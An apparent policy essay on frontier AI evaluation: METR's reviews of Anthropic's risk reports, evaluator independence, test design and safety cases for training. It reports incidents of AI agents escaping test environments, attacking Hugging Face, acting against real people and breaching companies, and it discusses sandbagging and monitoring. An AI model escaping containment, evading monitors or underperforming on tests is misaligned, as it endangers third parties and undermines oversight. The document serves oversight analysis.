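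### What the laws leave undefined

Most of these laws hold developers responsible for evaluating their models but do not define a valid evaluation. A prosecutor can prove that a company skipped a promised test much more easily than that the test was too weak. A detailed framework with demanding tests therefore creates more ways to break the law than a vague one, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the company to promise little. Public criticism of weak frameworks counters this incentive, but only if readers can recognise a weak test.

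Lawmakers have a good reason not to name particular tests, since models can saturate a benchmark within months, but they could specify the properties of a sound test. A law could require developers to remove a model's refusals before measuring its knowledge, compare its score with that of suitable people, and state beforehand which result would change their conclusion. These requirements would remain useful after a benchmark became obsolete. The STREAM standard already lists most of them for chemical and biological tests, and the European Code imposes some of them on its signatories.

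American officials have begun work that might supply the rest. CAISI sought public comment on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also revived a consortium of about 280 organisations, with task groups on the science of evaluation and on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency has published no record of what the consortium has achieved since 2024.

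Self-improvement has the least legal coverage of the three dangers. No government in the table has set a threshold for it, and Trahan's revised bill would require disclosure and audits but might not set one. Ziosi lists self-improvement among the problems that California still has to address. When Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, the consequences therefore depended on what it had promised in its own policy. California could penalise the company for breaking those promises, but not for promising too little.

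## What outside evaluators add, and what limits them

The laws mostly leave developers to judge their own models, so it matters whether an outsider would reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its risk reports. Both times it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but in spring 2026 it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. In November it also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold, which it thought the company's models might already have crossed and Anthropic did not believe they had reached.

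### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from its automating any kind of research was therefore very low. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

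METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent, but only the second group's opinion would support the claim that the risk is very low.

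Five of the sixteen had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it noted that Anthropic had followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since the questions in the main table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

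Anthropic reasonably asked its staff whether the model could take over their work, since they knew what the work involved and saturated benchmarks could not show whether the model could do it. METR doubted that people can judge this reliably, because developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

METR also found a gap in the argument. If AI ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, so showing that a model cannot replace a researcher doesn't show that it cannot dangerously accelerate research. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, relying on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

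Anyone trained in survey design could have made most of these criticisms after reading the questionnaire. The case therefore supports requiring developers to publish their survey questions and the full range of answers, which is cheaper than putting evaluators inside the company. It also shows that a review can help correct the public record, since METR expected Anthropic to fix the miscounted answer. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model and expected the company to update the public text to match the later one.

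### A threshold at exactly two

By August the question was whether research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, which is the company's threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

In the published report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

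Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version's figures for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

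METR's "plausible" describes the evidence better than Anthropic's "not yet", because a result this close to the threshold cannot show which side of it the company is on. Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5 per cent below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could defend its wording, because its best estimate was below the threshold and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. Both could still agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

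METR's reading was close to what Anthropic had written privately. Anthropic's private and public statements differed more from each other, and only someone who had read both could notice this. This supports giving an evaluator the right to read the private version of a risk report and say publicly whether the published version is a fair summary. That would take far less work than repeating the company's measurements.

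### What METR saw and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its November findings on its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, which it staffed with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. A German translation of METR's text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists data on each stage of training and Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material METR received. METR's access had limits, but Rodriguez reports that Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected.

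METR has also reviewed Anthropic with much less access. In October, for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. The table compares the terms.

| METR's work | What it was based on | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
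|---|---|---|---|
| Spring review, automated research | The February report, survey questions, a private supplement and correspondence | Could veto publication or redact | Nothing |
| October review, misalignment | The internal August report | Could veto publication or redact | Nothing |
| November assessment, acceleration | Internal data, documents and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

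Anthropic made the most redactions where METR had seen the most material. An evaluator who reads only a finished report has little confidential information to reveal, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been. The veto is more troubling, even though Anthropic never used it in these cases, because a company that can block an unfavourable review may influence it without redacting anything. METR said in spring that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

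In November METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers how far they depended on redacted evidence. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions matter more because of this ambiguity. Readers would lose little by relying on one competent evaluator if the evidence were clear, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

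Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hand rivals a road map, which is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he also called the material commercially sensitive and described the redactions as a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing. Neither reason explains why METR should be the only outsider to see the evidence. Another evaluator could read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Adding a second evaluator would slightly increase the risk of a leak but greatly reduce how much the public must take on trust. AISI is an obvious candidate, but METR's *Featured Research* lists it as a partner, so a university team might be more independent.

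*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) is about how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the problem in the title, because METR saw evidence there but everyone else received mainly METR's opinion.

Close access does not always require evaluators to withhold information that matters to their conclusions. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. The study covered agents' misbehaviour and the companies' defences, which probably reveal less about how to train a better model than evaluations of self-improvement do. Embedded evaluators may therefore be able to publish more about loss of control than about self-improvement.

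### Dependence without fees

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it uses models and computing credit they give it. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that some of its people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy of weighing possible bias against the skills a project needs.

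Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a different conflict of interest. It also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this. An Accenture evaluator who reached a conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic could jeopardize that partnership, while METR would mainly risk not being invited back.

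Paying evaluators from an independent fund would reduce financial conflicts of interest but do little about access. A developer could still refuse to let a fully funded METR examine an unreleased model. Only a legal right of access would remove the pressure this puts on evaluators, which is why Kokotajlo wants legislation to set how extensive evaluations must be.

Companies also control how long outside evaluators have to test a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its public release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Such a short test may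 miss dangerous capabilities that a longer one would find, so evaluators should publish how long they had with their results.

The shortage of skilled people makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many qualified evaluators. Disclosure and mixed teams seem more practical, particularly if the teams include academics with no ties to the companies.

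Even a specialist evaluator knows only part of the field. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early proxy for automation in other sciences, reasoning that a model that could not automate AI research could presumably not automate weapons research. METR thought this likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. One evaluator inside each company would therefore not be enough to check all three dangers.

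### Government testers by the same standard

The best evidence that AISI adds something comes from the developers' own documents. In the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, which they would have little reason to do if their own staff had already found them. But vulnerabilities are unusually easy to agree on, because the developer can repeat the attack and see it work. Nobody can check so directly whether research has doubled in speed. AISI's record is therefore good evidence for having outsiders search for faults, but weaker evidence that they judge thresholds better than developers do.

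AISI and OpenAI also got opposite results on whether Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack forbidden targets. The two tests used different temptations and counted different things, so their results could have conflicted even if one organisation had designed both.

The US centre does not depend on companies for its budget, but it is exposed to political pressure. The White House removed its head after four days and later stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer reports that in May the Department of Commerce took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic hid much of METR's evidence, but METR could still publish its conclusions and tell readers what was missing, which the US centre could not do after June.

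The system cards that credit AISI do not mention the US centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre found nothing, because its results may have stayed inside the government, but it does mean that outsiders cannot judge the quality of its work. Changing that would require legal protection for the centre's leadership and a duty to publish at least its conclusions, rather than a larger budget.

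AISI appears to have more influence over its government than the US centre. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. That helps the institute's findings reach people who can act on them, though a future government could use the same closeness to pressure the institute.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that one official both sets the federal cyber standard and applies it. The objection also applies to companies. Anthropic set the acceleration threshold at two, estimated its own acceleration, and decided how to describe an estimate just below the threshold.

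Liu proposes that the Department of Defense designate federally funded research centres as assessors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

These centres would be more independent of developers than METR is, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, but they would be less independent of the government. Liu considers it an advantage that they already work with the agencies running the cyber assessment. However, they would also be expected to catch those agencies' mistakes, and a centre that depends on federal contracts may hesitate to contradict its sponsor. The proposal would work better if assessors sent their findings to Congress as well as to the sponsoring agency.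 It suits classified subjects, such as nuclear weapons, better than self-improvement, where the companies hold the evidence and METR has more experience.

### What would show that the evaluator matters

In both of its reviews of automated research, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but found the case for it weaker than Anthropic had presented it. The outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons for Mythos 5.1 did the same. Three cases involving one company are too few to establish a bias. Developers also tend to publish the conclusion that risk is low, so a reviewer who disagrees will nearly always see more risk, even if the developer was fair.

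In a fairer comparison, the developer and the outside evaluator would each write down a number, such as a probability or an estimated acceleration, before seeing the other's. If neither were biased, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and six disagreements would all go the same way only about 3 per cent of the time (2 × ½⁶). If the developer were more optimistic in all six, that would be fairly strong evidence of bias.

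That would compare how different judges assess the same evidence. To find out whether it matters who designs a test, OpenAI and AISI could each run both of their tests on the same version of Astra. If Astra did badly in AISI's simulation no matter who ran it, the test's design would explain the difference in results. If OpenAI got more reassuring results than AISI from both tests, the difference would come from how the two organisations run and mark them.

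The benefit may also come from having a second reader, whether or not that reader is an outsider. Anthropic already has staff review its risk reports. It gave METR a copy of the internal review of its February report, and in a 2025 pilot METR received a draft review of the company's sabotage report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic could publish these internal reviews beside METR's so that readers could compare them. If its staff had already objected to the 50 per cent option in the survey, METR's main contribution was to make the objection public. If they had missed the problem, that would be some evidence that outsiders notice things insiders do not.

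## How early tests must be built and run

Even an independent evaluator can only use tests that exist when a model arrives. Someone must finish building each test before models become too capable for it to measure, and someone must run it before the model can do the harm in question. A company can meet one deadline and still miss the other, for example by building a good test of weapons knowledge but first running it after release, when it prevents nothing. Testing every model on the day it finishes training also reveals little if models already score near the test's maximum.

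### Building tests for models that do not exist yet

Suppose time horizons double every four months and a new suite of tasks takes a year to build. Horizons will double three times in that year, so the designers need tasks eight times as long as those that suit today's models. In general, if the suite takes L months to build and horizons double every D months, the designers must multiply today's task length by 2 to the power L ÷ D. If the best model now has a 16-hour horizon, the new suite needs tasks of about 128 hours, which is more than three working weeks. To stay useful for a year after it is finished, it also needs some tasks of about 1,024 hours, or six months of work.

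Longer tasks also take longer to prepare, because METR measures their length by having people do them. Timing three attempts at each of 30 128-hour tasks would take 11,520 hours, nearly six years of work for one person. Hiring more people would shorten the wait, but timing a six-month task would still take six months. Designers will probably have to estimate many task lengths instead of measuring them.

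The calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's original estimate was seven months, which multiplies horizons by about 3.3 in a year, as *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR had noted that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points to support this. If designers had planned for seven months and the true figure was four, models would have outgrown the test suite about five months before it was finished.

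The Second Thoughts article *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge the AIs of 2027. METR's larger suite can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, so anyone who needed a year to replace it should have begun when the best model's horizon reached two hours. OpenAI's o3 had almost reached that in early 2025, at 110 minutes. METR did not publish much longer tasks until November 2026, nine months after it judged the suite nearly saturated.

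Anthropic also had few useful tests left by February, because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of those for autonomy and AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to define the next level of dangerous capability, and the tests that would warn of it, before training a model at the level below. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections in May 2025, its policy described the next capability thresholds in general terms but did not include the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October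 2024 revision. Tests written in 2023 might have saturated too, but the original commitment gave the company a deadline for having the next ones ready.

### Whether to set standards early

The argument for waiting is that an early standard may measure the wrong thing and be hard to withdraw. For example, a law that made self-replication the test for loss of control would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

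Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, could become another example. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want adjustable limits, based on perplexity and other evaluations, on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity and set before reasoning models appeared would have missed one of the largest recent advances.

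Standards are hard to withdraw mainly when they are written into law. Companies revise their policies often, so this difficulty is a weak reason for a company to delay writing its own standard.

The argument against waiting is that no one can be held to a threshold that has no test. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI set no threshold for long-range autonomy or the undermining of safeguards because they did not yet meet all five, and fifteen months later its agents broke out of their test environment.

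A crude threshold might not have prevented the attack, but without one, OpenAI had to decide afterwards which work to stop and under what conditions to restart it. If a company's obligations begin only once a test is mature, the company also has a reason not to hurry to finish the test.

### Fixing the procedure and revising the tests

Lawmakers can avoid some of this trouble by specifying who must test, at what stage, and what they must publish, while letting evaluators change the tests. OpenAI now supports something close to this. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for compulsory national requirements based on capability, and for "meaningful action over policy perfection". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company also wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Agreement on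 what counts as good evidence should be easier to reach than agreement on a benchmark, and should last longer.

Under this approach, a company could replace an inconvenient test with an easier one and still follow the procedure. Outsiders may also disagree about whether it did. Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional that people soon argued online about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after California's disclosure rules took effect.

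Running the old and new tests on the same models would make it easier to spot a replacement chosen for its convenient results. METR did this in January with its larger suite. The procedure could also specify when work on a replacement must start. In the example above, work would have to start when the best model's horizon reaches an eighth of the longest horizon the suite can reliably measure.

### When in a model's life to test it

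METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the usual times for testing as before deployment, during training and after deployment. "Deployment" can mean public release or use by the company's own staff. These may be months apart, so the table separates them.

| Time of test | What it can help prevent | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Outsiders getting dangerous help from the model | Harm that has already happened inside the company |
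| Before internal use | Staff giving a dangerous model access to code and research | Failures that appear only in long or varied work |
| During training | Harm from the unfinished model, or further training that makes it more dangerous | Abilities that later training or better tools will add |
| Continuously | Harm getting worse once it has begun | Abilities the model has not yet used |

Testing before release is best suited to weapons capabilities, but testers may have very little time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. Testers have also had to work with checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final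 models.

Testing a model for self-improvement just before release can be far too late, because the model can help build its successors while it is still internal. According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three recent internal models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, so the oldest had spent 14 to 18 weeks inside the company.

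The same delay matters for loss of control, because a company's own staff may give agents access to its code and internal systems. METR noted in its report on GPT-5 that some of the main dangers can arise before release, so it also considered whether slightly more advanced models would be dangerous. It thought developers should ideally assess this before or during training, using their actual training plans.

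Company policies don't always cover this period. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework applies its risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight. It might not cover an internal model that greatly sped up research but obeyed every instruction.

Even a thorough test before internal use will miss some failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some staff limited use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Because it had started with a few users, OpenAI could make these changes before many people relied on the model.

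Some models cause problems before anyone can use them. On 20 September, an OpenAI model that was still in training exploited an error in its network settings and reached an outside chatbot. A test run after training, just before internal use, would have been too late to prevent this. A company can test checkpoints during training, or train smaller models first, as OpenAI did in August while its largest planned run was on hold. Smaller models are a good guide to how a larger one will behave only if behaviour changes gradually with scale.

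Monitoring is one part of continuous checking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored work. A month without suspicious activity doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because monitoring reveals only what the model is doing.

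Evaluators can also repeat capability tests throughout the year. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned regular assessments of each company as a whole instead of individual models. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly assessments and eightfold between annual ones. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have offices, hardware and internal access at Anthropic, which should let them examine new models without waiting for a release date. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

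### Safety cases before training

A test run during training can show that a company should stop, but somebody first has to decide whether it is safe to start. One way to decide is to use a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, which includes training and fine-tuning.

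A developer who claims that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company might support this with three smaller claims: the model has no route to the internet, monitors will detect an attempt to find one, and staff can stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as attempts to break out, trials of the monitors and a rehearsed shutdown. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the run is safe.

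The September incident shows why each part needs checking. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A safety case supported only by evidence of good detection would have been wrong, because the automatic stop failed even though detection worked.

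OpenAI published its proposal on 29 September, during the pause that followed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines include keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and blocking a run if the model recognises tests too often. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It was still writing the framework two days before frontier training resumed.

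By November the requirement was firmer. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the jobs.

Safety cases are harder to write when capability tests can't rule out dangerous abilities. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose tests could not rule out catastrophic abilities or the ability to sandbag and undermine monitoring. The developer of such a model can't rely on low scores, so it has to show that the model is unlikely to misbehave or that the developer's defences would hold if it did. Before training, the developer also has no finished model to examine, so its case depends on predictions from earlier models.

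### When testing does the damage

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, and agents in AISI's July runs acted against real people. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had breached three companies during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. To measure a model's full ability, evaluators switch off safeguards, supply tools and set very hard tasks, and agents are most likely to break rules under much the same conditions.

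After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It isolated risky programs more strongly, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and arranged the network so that one break-in would not be enough to get out. The September model still found a gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI resumed both on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

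OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape these environments, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Using the strongest models is probably necessary, since a weaker model might miss a gap that the next one finds. The company also needs a second barrier around the one under test, because these models may succeed in breaking out.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. A delay of two and a half hours, as in September, would still have left more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like, so the live detection in September is better evidence that the monitors work.

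Containment makes tests less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot do much of the work it would do for a customer, and an artificial network may help it recognise a test. Evaluators can measure what a model can do in the isolated environment, then study its ordinary behaviour through limited, closely monitored internal use. If a company stopped all tests until containment was perfect, it would know less about a model it had already built. OpenAI reduced this problem by prioritising safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to the new environments.

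### Acting on forecasts and acting on measurements

A company that waits for measured results will often act late. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was speeding up, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR couldn't rule out that explanation for Anthropic's acceleration until November, after seeing the company's private data.

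Forecasts, such as the one behind Anthropic's November determination, can come earlier, but they can be too low or too high. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration either. A company relying on those forecasts would have prepared too slowly. A forecast that is too high leads to needless delay. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast before its date arrives, and a company can choose the one that suits it.

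How sure a company should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model will cross a threshold before the next assessment, H the harm that early safeguards would avoid if it does, and C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Acting early is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is nine times C, the company should act once p exceeds 10 per cent. Requiring a statistically clear measurement would demand much stronger evidence. The lower end of METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.5, so a company that waited for the whole interval to lie above a threshold of two would not yet have acted.

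False alarms can harm companies. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and staff and governments may stop listening to companies that warn too often. Forecasts are therefore best used to trigger precautions that a company can reverse, such as closer monitoring or a delayed training run. Lifting those precautions should require measured results, because a company under commercial pressure can always find an optimistic forecast.
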